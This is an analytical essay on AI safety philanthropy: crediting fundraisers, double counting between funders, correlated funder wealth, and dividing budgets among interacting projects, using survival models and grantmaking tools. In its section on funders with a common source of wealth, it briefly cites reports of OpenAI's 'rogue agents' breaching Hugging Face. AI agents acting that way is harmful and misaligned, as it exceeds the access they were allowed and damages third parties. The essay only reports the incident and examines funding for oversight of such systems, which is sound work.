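Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, has tried to make fundraisers' claims comparable. Whitfield (2025), in *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, asks each organisation to multiply its recorded donations by the share that happened only because of its influence. In the evaluations Whitfield cites, the best guesses for this share ranged from 26% to 50%. At those rates, an organisation that recorded $1 million would claim between $260,000 and $500,000 before other adjustments.

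Organisations usually estimate this share by surveying donors. Whitfield recommends weighting the answers by gift size, because some organisations find that large donors are less likely to say they would have given less without the organisation. If nine donors give $1,000 each and credit the organisation for their gifts, and a tenth gives $91,000 and does not, an unweighted survey gives a share of 90%, but the true share of the money is 9%.

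The toolkit also stops an organisation from counting the same gift in two years. An organisation can count the expected lifetime value of a pledge when someone signs it, or count the donations as they arrive. If it counts the lifetime value, it has to exclude later donations from people whose pledges it has counted.

Giving What We Can uses a fixed rule to divide credit for pledges that involve two organisations. Its 2025 guidance assigns $10,000 to the work that causes each new pledge, whether Giving What We Can or a partner does it, and a further $5,000 to Giving What We Can for supporting the donor afterwards. The amounts are conventions, but they prevent both organisations from claiming the whole pledge.

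Without such an agreement, two organisations can each claim all of a gift that depended on both of them, even if the donor answers their surveys honestly. Whitfield's suggested questions for donors include who else deserves thanks, which could reveal the overlap if the organisations compared answers.

Differences in method can also hide how much the organisations achieve. *Rethink Priorities webinar* describes a 2026 study of 22 fundraising organisations. Among those with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the variation in their estimates came from method rather than differences between their donors.

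### Waiting for someone else to pay

A donor who expects others to fill a gap may do better by keeping their own plans quiet. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should receive up to $6 million, while the donor would have supported up to $8 million. Sempere's second post on Shapley values sets out the dilemma in rounded figures. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less from others, and SCI would receive $6 million in total. If the donor said nothing until everyone else had given, SCI would receive $7 million.

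A donor who announces the gift in effect funds GiveWell's next choice instead of SCI. This matters only because the donor and GiveWell disagree about how much SCI should get. In Founders Pledge's model, everyone shares the same priorities, so no donor has a reason to hide anything.

Sempere proposes that the donor and GiveWell divide the gain from cooperating equally, as the Shapley value would. The donor might give part of the million to SCI on top of GiveWell's $6 million, and the rest to GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. To divide the gain fairly, they would need to know what the donor would have done alone, where any displaced money would go, and how much each side values the results. Sempere notes that the two sides' valuations may not be comparable, and claims only that the solution is workable.

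Large funders can reduce the incentive to wait by not always filling the gap. Hoffman writes in *GiveWell* that the organization recommended that a major funder sometimes commit to leaving GiveWell's top charities partly unfunded, to avoid crowding out other donors. According to a later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has taken a different approach since 2016. It gives to those charities from a budget that doesn't depend on the size of their funding gaps. A small donor's gift therefore no longer reduces the foundation's total, although it could still affect which charity gets the money.

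Two large funders may also wait for each other. Suppose funders A and B each have $1 million, and every project costs $1 million. Both value a shared project at 100. Each also has a favourite project, which it values at 70 and the other funder values at 40. A favourite project that gets half the money achieves half its value.

| Hypothetical outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for the shared project, B for its favourite | 140 | 170 |
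| They split the cost and put the rest into their favourites | 155 | 155 |
| Both wait too long and fund only their favourites | 110 | 110 |

A does better by waiting if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pay. B can reason the same way, and then nobody pays for the project both consider best. If they agree to split the cost, neither has to guess whether the other will pay.

A conditional offer can also break the deadlock by giving other funders a reason to commit. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders also contributed $10 million. Lightcone Commons is a platform through which several donors make grants together. Such an offer also makes it easy to claim the same money twice, since Tallinn could take credit for bringing in the other funders' $10 million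 and they could take credit for releasing his.

### One dollar in several rows

Manifund, a platform where people publicly raise money for projects, lists the main AI safety funders in its bulletin. The figures below are from the 1 November 2026 edition, and many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
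| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |

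The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that some money may appear in more than one row, because some of these organisations fund others on the list. For example, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety and also makes its own grants. If BlueDot passes on a dollar from Coefficient, both can list that dollar as a grant.

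Manifund doesn't expect these repeats to change the overall picture much, and that seems right. Even if every dollar in the rows for BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared elsewhere, the 2026 total would fall by only $23 million, or just over 1%. The repeats matter more for judging a single organisation. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had granted $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by November, equal to almost two fifths of the $7 million Manifund reported for the year. A donor who wanted to know how much new money Manifund attracts would need to exclude those grants.

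We can count each dollar once by counting it either when it leaves its original donor or when it reaches the people who do the work. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a fund, which gives it to a second fund, which gives it to a laboratory. The three grants add up to $3 million, but the total under either rule is $1 million, apart from any fees. If the second fund chose a better laboratory than the donor would have, it can still claim the improvement, but not the whole value of the laboratory's work.

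A growing row doesn't always mean new money either. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-change grant programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it, so some of BlueDot's growth may be work that Coefficient used to fund directly. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and planned to put most of its remaining $3.7 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons and about $0.9 million into its own successor.

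The growth in the total is also less certain than the table suggests. Coefficient's $1 billion is an allocation for catastrophic risks, so some of it may go to risks other than AI. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview, an adviser to wealthy donors, by doubling Longview's total for the first half of the year. The November edition uses Longview's own target of $200 million instead.

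The $250 million forecast for the OpenAI Foundation looks particularly uncertain. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Manifund cites a report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September across all its programmes, including medicine. The forecast may be reasonable for grants the foundation approves in 2026, but less reasonable for money that reaches safety researchers that year.

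### How new money changes the value of a grant

Much larger sums may follow. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) says it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that is for global health charities, an increase that Coefficient calls a one-off.

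The largest new source of funding could be Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company. On that estimate, the pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. If the founders keep the same stakes, every $100 billion change in the valuation changes that figure by about $10 billion. In early 2026 Transformer expected a public share offering within a year, which would make more of this wealth available to give.

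Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, or when. In May the technology executive Nan Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of that a year, or $37 billion, and 5% of the annual giving went to AI safety, it would match the 2026 total in Manifund's table. But Transformer points out that such pledges needn't be binding, and that very rich people often give little at first.

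New money changes both q and W. Having more funders raises the chance that somebody else would have paid for a good project. Displaced money probably also does less good, because funders will already have paid for the best projects. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* draws on Ransohoff's warning that money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

The table applies the displacement formula to a project whose value is always 100.

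| Hypothetical situation | q | W | Impact of paying for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new money | 0.6 | 70 | 82 |
| After it, with few good projects left | 0.9 | 40 | 46 |
| After it, with many new organisations to fund | 0.9 | 70 | 73 |
| After it, for a project the new donors avoid | 0.1 | 40 | 94 |

Existing funders may therefore do more good by choosing projects that the new donors won't support. In the table's second situation, a project worth 50 would be a slightly better choice than one worth 100 if the new donors were unlikely to fund the first (q = 0.1) and likely to fund the second (q = 0.9).

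Some organisations can't accept the new money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, and has been even stricter in practice. In Transformer's view, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, are also unlikely to get much from sales of Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic's staff pay for research that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, Coefficient has more to spend on groups like these, and W could be high if Coefficient wants to support them.

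Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, argued in December 2025 that donations are worth more before a large influx of funding than after it. Early grants can also complement later ones by paying organisations to hire and train people, so that the organisations can grow quickly when more money arrives.

A funder that expects Anthropic's staff to support a project may stop paying for it before their donations arrive. In 2022, charities that had counted on grants from the Future Fund lost them when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Kaufman told Transformer that donations from Anthropic's employees would not be subject to the kind of legal claims for repayment that followed FTX's collapse. But the amount they give depends on Anthropic's valuation, which could fall sharply if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

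### Funders with a common source of wealth

A project that needs only one of several possible funders to say yes is safe only if the funders are unlikely to say no for the same reason.

Suppose a project needs money from only one of two funders, both of whose wealth is in AI shares. There is a 10% chance of a crash that prevents both from paying. Without a crash, each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. Each funder therefore fails 19% of the time. Both fail 10.9% of the time, three times as often as the 3.6% expected if their failures were independent. A second funder with unrelated wealth would be a better backup even if it refused 30% of the time, since both funders would then fail only 5.7% of the time.

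Funders in Manifund's table share some donors. Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from donors other than her and Moskovitz, so the couple provided most of the rest. Moskovitz also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn funds the rest. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both contributed to Lightcone Commons too. The dollars are different in each case, so this isn't double counting, but all three sources could shrink at once if Moskovitz's wealth or priorities changed.

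Funders can also share judgements. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is one of the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from Manifund and the old Long-Term Future Fund. A project that fails to persuade one of these funders may fail with the others for the same reason. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of AI safety funding and has urged new funders to correct its blind spots.

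When funders share a source of wealth, q and W in the displacement formula change together. During a boom, a grant from an unrelated donor might be worth only 46, as in the table above. After a crash, other funders might have only a 10% chance of paying (q = 0.1), and they would have better projects left to fund with any money they saved, so W might be 80. The same grant would then be worth 98.

TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for independent scrutiny just as the case for it got stronger. The funding at risk includes grants like the $36 million Coefficient gave to Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The need for scrutiny would probably grow if prices fell after a serious accident, or if struggling companies cut their safety teams. If prices fell because AI progress had stalled, there might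 be less to scrutinise.

Some newer funders are more independent. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. The GTR AI Safety Fund relies on €50 million from the German technology investor Jan Beckers. His money is separate from Moskovitz's and Anthropic's, but a general fall in technology shares might affect all three.

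## Dividing a budget among interacting interventions

A funder that can't afford every project usually estimates how much risk each one would remove per dollar, then funds them from highest to lowest until the money runs out. This works well if each project's effect doesn't depend on which others are funded, but if the projects interact, the best set may leave out the top-ranked project.

### Choosing a set of projects

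Suppose a funder has $2 million and is considering four projects that cost $1 million each. Two of them, test sets A and B, would test AI models for dangerous behaviour and catch mostly the same flaws. Of the other two, one supports negotiations for an AI treaty, and the other develops technology to verify that countries comply with it. The tests and the treaty work don't affect each other.

| Hypothetical choice | Reduction in risk (points) |
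|---|---|
| Test set A | 3.0 |
| Test set B | 2.8 |
| Negotiations | 0.5 |
| Verification | 0.2 |
| Test sets A and B | 3.4 |
| Test set A and negotiations | 3.5 |
| Negotiations and verification | 4.5 |

A funder who ranks the projects separately would buy both test sets, which together remove 3.4 points. A more careful funder would choose test set A and then re-estimate what each remaining project would add. Test set B would now add only 0.4 points and the negotiations 0.5, so this funder would pick the negotiations and remove 3.5 points in total. The best pair is the two lowest-ranked projects, which together remove 4.5 points.

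A minimum standard for each project causes the same problem. If the funder requires each project to remove at least 1 point per $1 million, it rejects both treaty projects, although together they remove 2.25 points per $1 million. Most of their value comes from the 3.8-point interaction term, which separate estimates leave out.

Choosing step by step is much safer when the projects are substitutes. Suppose all projects cost the same, none does harm, and each adds no more when others are in place than it would alone. If the best pair would remove V points, at least one of its members removes V/2 or more alone, so the funder's first choice does too. If that first choice removes F points, adding the best pair to it would bring the total to at least V, so one member of the pair must add at least (V − F)/2. The funder's two choices therefore remove at least three quarters of V.

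This guarantee does not hold for complements. If neither treaty project achieved anything alone, a funder who chose one project at a time would never fund either, no matter how much the two could achieve together.

Checking every possible set of projects is impractical when there are many. But 20 projects form only 190 pairs, and most of those probably interact too weakly to matter. A funder can get much of the benefit of a full check by looking for projects that would catch the same failures, and for projects that are nearly useless without another project.

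### Other reasons to spread money

Funders often spread their money for reasons unrelated to interactions, such as diminishing returns. Suppose a testing team's first $1 million would remove 2 points of risk and its second only 0.5, while security work would remove 1.5 points for its first $1 million. A funder with $2 million should give half to each, even though neither affects the other.

Another reason to split a budget is uncertainty about whether a project will work. Suppose two unrelated projects each have a 50% chance of success, and a successful project removes 2 points of risk with the whole budget or 1 point with half. Funding one project and splitting the money both remove 1 point on average, but splitting reduces the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, describes people who prefer the split as averse to the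 risk of making no difference. Someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe has no reason to prefer the split in this case.

People may also be unsure about values. When Rethink Priorities announced a fund that gives to several causes, it argued that humility about both facts and values favours diversification. Uncertainty about values matters a great deal when choosing between AI safety and animal welfare, but less when choosing between two AI projects with the same goal.

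These reasons lead to different decisions if the budget shrinks. With diminishing returns, a funder who loses half the money should keep whichever part of the portfolio does the most good. In the four-project example, however, a funder whose budget falls from $2 million to $1 million should drop both treaty projects and buy test set A, which wasn't in the original portfolio.

### A model with several risks

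Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks when any one of them would be fatal. The chance of surviving all of them is

(s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂) … (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

Here sᵢ is the chance of surviving risk i without new spending, and vᵢ is the amount spent on it. The "addressability" aᵢ is how much each unit of spending raises that chance. The model assumes that every dollar spent on a risk has the same effect and that the budget is too small to eliminate any risk.

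Spending slightly more on risk i raises overall survival in proportion to aᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ), which equals 1/(sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ). The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest value of sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ. Elga and colleagues call the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ "complacency", since a high value means that a risk is either unlikely to kill us or hard to reduce. As money goes to the risk with the lowest total, that total rises until it matches the next lowest, and from then on the two risks share the money equally. If the budget T ends up divided among k risks, each of them receives

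vᵢ = T/k + (average ratio of the k funded risks − sᵢ/aᵢ).

Suppose the chance of surviving loss of control is 30% and the chance of surviving an engineered pandemic is 45%. The budget is 1, and spending all of it on either risk would raise the chance of surviving that risk by 30 percentage points. Dividing each starting chance by this gain gives ratios of 1 for loss of control and 1.5 for the pandemic. The first half of the budget should go to loss of control, which brings the sum of its ratio and its spending up to 1.5, and the rest should be divided equally. Loss of control therefore receives 0.75 and the pandemic 0.25.

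| Hypothetical spending | Survive loss of control | Survive pandemic | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| All on loss of control | 60% | 45% | 27.0% |
| 0.75 on loss of control, 0.25 on pandemic | 52.5% | 52.5% | 27.6% |
| Equal split | 45% | 60% | 27.0% |
| All on pandemic | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |

Spending the money roughly doubles the chance of survival, but the best split raises that chance only 0.6 percentage points above what an equal split achieves. Small errors in the split matter little because the loss grows with the square of the error. In this example, misallocating a tenth of the budget lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points.

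Mistakes in dividing the budget matter more when the two risks' survival chances are far apart. If the chances are 4% and 40% and the risks are equally addressable, the whole budget should go to the deadlier risk. That gives a 13.6% chance of surviving both, compared with about 10.5% for an equal split.

The model has no diminishing returns, so its only reason for spreading money is that the risks are complements. This reason largely disappears when the risks are small. Suppose the survival chances are 90% and 98%, and the whole budget would add 1.5 points to either. The ratios of survival chance to gain are then 60 and about 65, and a budget of 1 can't close that gap, so all the money should go to the larger risk. That raises overall survival by 1.47 points, compared with 1.42 for an equal split. For risks of this size, any strong case for spreading money has to come from diminishing returns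 or something else outside the model.

When layers of defence protect a single route, the same assumption of constant returns favours concentrating the budget on one layer. In the earlier example, refusals fail 50% of the time and health defences 40%. Suppose the budget could cut either failure rate by 30 percentage points. Spending it all on health defences leaves a 5% risk (0.5 × 0.1), spending it all on refusals leaves 8% (0.2 × 0.4), and splitting it equally leaves 8.75% (0.35 × 0.25). In practice, returns on each layer usually diminish, which again favours spreading the money.

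### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in line with the model's recommendations. Each participant played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and split a hypothetical $100 million among three risks. In the original experiment in November 2023, 783 of the 1,199 Americans recruited online finished and passed an attention check. Each solved six problems from a set of 120.

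Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. This comparison seems to use allocations averaged over many people, which may exaggerate the effect, because when people favour different risks, their average allocation looks more even than their individual ones.

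The other mistake was giving too little weight to the chance of survival. Elga and colleagues modelled participants' choices with two weights, one for favouring risks with low survival chances and one for favouring risks that are easy to reduce. Participants' weight for ease of reduction was about four fifths of the value that would best match the ideal allocations, but their weight for low survival chances was only about a quarter of its corresponding value. Random errors alone would probably have reduced both weights by similar proportions.

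In January 2024, the researchers gave the same 120 problems to new participants in two other formats. One described how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of the disaster. The other also stated the factor by which spending the whole budget on a risk would multiply the chance of surviving it, which should make the problem easier. In Elga's earlier example, the factors would be 2.25 and 2, so the better choice is obvious.

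| Format | Participants | Weight on low survival chance | Weight on addressability | Correlation with best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of disaster | 783 | 0.97 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Increase in the chance of survival | 797 | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Increase in survival, with multiplying factor | 492 | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.52 |
| Best allocations | – | 3.63 | 2.98 | – |

Neither format helped, and both may have made the allocations worse. The multiplying factor also confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Across all three groups, 2,072 people passed.

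Elga and colleagues conclude that the format had little effect, partly because average allocations did not differ between groups. But those averages could not have differed, because each person's three shares sum to the whole budget and so always average a third. The groups' allocations correlated at 0.83 to 0.90, which is better evidence that the groups responded similarly to each problem, though it doesn't rule out some differences.

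A separate experiment found a similar insensitivity with smaller risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played up to 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing everything they had earned and earning nothing more. They could pay to halve the risk for that round, and pay again to halve it again. They spent too much on the smaller risks and too little on the larger ones, so they lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy.

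Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers choose among several complete allocations rather than compare interventions one at a time. Each allocation would be labelled with its estimated effect on the chance that any catastrophe occurs. In the four-project example, a funder would see totals of 3.4, 3.5 and 4.5 points and could easily choose the treaty pair. The experiments did not test this format. To label the allocations, analysts would still have the difficult task of estimating how the projects work together.

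These results come from members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want the research repeated with policymakers. They also call the assumption of constant returns unrealistic. The hypothetical risks were often very large. In the exchange with Elga about small risks, Grilo pointed out that the three disasters in one problem had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving an initial survival chance below 0.1%. Ignoring survival chances matters far less when every risk is small.

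### The S-process

Some AI safety funders use software to build their portfolios. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators, called recommenders, specified how much good the next dollar would do for each application at each level of funding. Tallinn did the same for the recommenders to determine how much money to entrust to each. The software then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving money to the application that the recommender values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the simulated result, revise their figures and run the simulation again. This produces a list of grants, which Tallinn can adjust. The 2025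 list totaled $34.3 million.

Because recommenders take turns, a project can get money if just one of them is enthusiastic. In 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views and directed about a tenth of the total.

A project's value curve depends on how much money that project receives, not on which other projects are funded. The S-process therefore represents diminishing returns within projects but not interactions between them. Recommenders can correct for substitutes by hand. For example, if the simulation funds test set A, a recommender can lower the value they assign to test set B before the next run.

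Complements are harder to handle. A recommender could enter the treaty projects at their first-in values of 0.5 and 0.2 points, and neither would get funded. Or the recommender could enter them at their last-in values of 4.3 and 4.0, which sum to 8.3 even though the pair removes only 4.5. The software might then fund the pair ahead of something better, or fund only one of them before the budget runs out. Treating the pair as a single application would solve the problem, as long as somebody notices that the two projects are complements.

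The fund does account for some interactions between funders. In 2023 another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had similar applicants and also drew on Tallinn's money. The fund entered that programme's grants into its own calculation first, to avoid giving applicants too much. In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of its recommendations. The algorithm gave a higher score to applicants who accepted a pledge, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. As with any claim of leverage, the higher score is justified only to the extent that the outside donors would otherwise have done less good with their money.

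Lightcone Commons extends the S-process to many funders at once. Funders and evaluators each enter the order in which they would like to spend money, and those who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose that, acting alone, a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. Together, the larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller funder pays $25,000, then the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000.

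If a funder changes their plans, the software recalculates everyone's grants, and the round ends only when every funder approves the result. This makes it harder to save money by waiting for others to pay, since the others can see the change and respond. But the platform still values each project separately, so it doesn't account for how the projects interact.

### Rethink Priorities' tools

Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* distinguishes between ranking options and dividing money among them. The organisation's earlier cost-effectiveness model could rank interventions, but Rethink Priorities did not intend it to show donors how to split a given sum. The organisation has since built tools for that purpose.

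The Portfolio Builder is a tool that divides a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users specify how quickly returns diminish in each area, how likely the spending is to do nothing or backfire, and how they feel about risk, and the tool calculates the split that scores best. In one example from Rethink Priorities, a donor who maximises expected value gives everything to existential risk, but the same donor with a little risk aversion gives everything to the other two areas.

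The Portfolio Builder assumes that results in the three areas are independent and ignores other funders. Rethink Priorities says a realistic assessment would need information about how the areas' results are related and what other funders do. It also urges caution in using the tool for charities within a single area, because their results are probably related. This caution applies to most choices between AI safety projects.

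The newer Cross-Cause Fund divides money among existing philanthropic funds. As Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains, the model starts from thousands to millions of simulations of what each fund achieves. It scores the results under several worldviews, which differ on questions such as how much animals matter and how much to discount unlikely benefits. Six methods of compromise between these worldviews each produce an allocation, and the model takes a weighted average. It distributes an assumed total of $200 million in steps of $2 million and reports the percentage each fund should get.

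After each step, the model lowers the value of giving more to the fund that just received money and leaves the value of giving to the others unchanged. Like the S-process, it represents diminishing returns but not interactions. If returns diminish and nothing interacts, building a portfolio in small steps finds the best split for any single set of values. But this method can easily miss a pair like the treaty projects, because neither project looks worth starting on its own.

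Rethink Priorities acknowledges the gap. It lists among the limitations that funders can attract or crowd out other funders, and that grant recipients can affect one another's chances of success. It suspects the second problem is most serious for AI, because several groups try to influence policy in the same countries and one bad campaign could harm the rest. The model would also need much finer detail to help with AI safety portfolios, since it divides money among whole funds rather than among the projects they support.

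### Judgement at Coefficient Giving and Longview

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, relies more on its staff's judgement. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes several AI teams organised by theme, which hedge between faster and slower AI progress, and another team that plans for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. To save time, the funder now requires approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant.

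*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, says that some of Coefficient's grants go to applicants and some to existing recipients that could grow. For the rest, staff identify a critical gap in the field, find someone to lead a project that would fill it, and help launch the project. Examples include technology to verify AI agreements, specialised auditors, and a credible scorecard of AI companies. Coefficient has shifted towards creating such projects because few good applications address these gaps.

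Looking for gaps is a practical way to find missing complements. A grantmaker who asks what a treaty would need to work may think of verification, even if a verification project would look useless on its own. But Coefficient also requires each grant to meet a minimum return, and a strict reading of that rule would exclude the treaty projects. Neither account describes a way to estimate how one grant changes the value of another. Two teams could fund tests that catch the same flaws unless someone notices the overlap.

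Longview also investigates one grant at a time. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, staff look for important, neglected problems on which they could make quick progress, then list promising projects. For each project they investigate, they ask what would happen if they did not recommend it, how it might fail and whether it could do harm. If at least two staff members consider a project exceptional, Longview recommends it to donors in a written report that includes predictions about its results. Asking what would happen without a recommendation should show whether another funder would pay, but it won't necessarily show that the project depends on another project nobody has funded.

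For its Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview Philanthropy also asks whether a project would benefit from a wider range of donors. The fund has more than 2,000 donors, and their support can help an organisation show that it is independent of AI companies and large funders. Donations can therefore be complements. A small grant from this fund might make a watchdog more credible, which would make a large funder's grant to it more useful.

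### One funder among many

Whether a catastrophe happens depends on what all funders achieve together, so the best portfolio for one funder can be very different from the best portfolio for the field. Rethink Priorities suggests working out the ideal allocation for the whole field, comparing it with actual spending, and supporting whatever is underfunded.

In the example where loss of control should receive 0.75 of the total budget and the pandemic 0.25, suppose other funders control half the money and divide it equally between the two. The remaining funder should then spend everything on loss of control, which brings the total for each risk to the ideal level. If it divided its own money 75 to 25, the pandemic would receive too much. A funder can therefore reasonably have an unbalanced portfolio when it corrects for what others spend.

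When interventions are complements or substitutes, someone else's grant can turn a project from the worst choice into the best. The table shows how much a funder with $1 million would achieve by paying for test set A or verification.

| Hypothetical grants by other funders | Added by test set A (points) | Added by verification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other projects | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Test set B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
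| Negotiations | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Test set B and negotiations | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Usually the funder won't know which row applies. If there is a probability p that someone else will pay for the negotiations, verification is worth 0.2 + 3.8p points on average. If nobody else will pay for test set B, verification is the better choice only when p is above 74%. If somebody else is certain to pay for it, the threshold falls to about 11%. The funder only needs to know enough about others' plans to tell whether p is above the relevant threshold.

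A conditional offer can remove much of this uncertainty. The funder could promise to pay for verification if another funder commits to the negotiations by a certain date, and otherwise buy test set A, so that it never pays for verification that nobody can use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges work similarly, but they depend on other donations to the same organisation rather than on funding for a partner project. The drawback of a conditional offer is delay, which could be serious if verification takes years to develop.

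Filling gaps also goes wrong when several funders see the same gap. If two funders each give $1 million to verification and it can use only $1 million, the other $1 million may achieve little. An organisation's ability to use more money doesn't prove there is a gap. When a commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, the grantmaker gave several possible explanations. An organisation might be trying to attract other donors, or its extra work might fall below Coefficient's minimum return. Coefficient might also have already approved a large grant, or not have had time to investigate. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant. That seems an easy way to help, because another funder should respond differently to each explanation.

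A donor with $100,000 can usually treat the rest of the field as fixed and give everything to one neglected project. Splitting the money would raise the donor's chance of making some difference, but wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe any further unless returns diminish at that scale. Coefficient can't simply take other funders' plans as given, because it accounts for more than half of the AI safety funding that Manifund expects in 2026. Its choices largely determine which gaps remain, and other funders adjust to them. But it can often fund two complementary projects by itself, while a smaller funder would have to find someone else to fund one of them.
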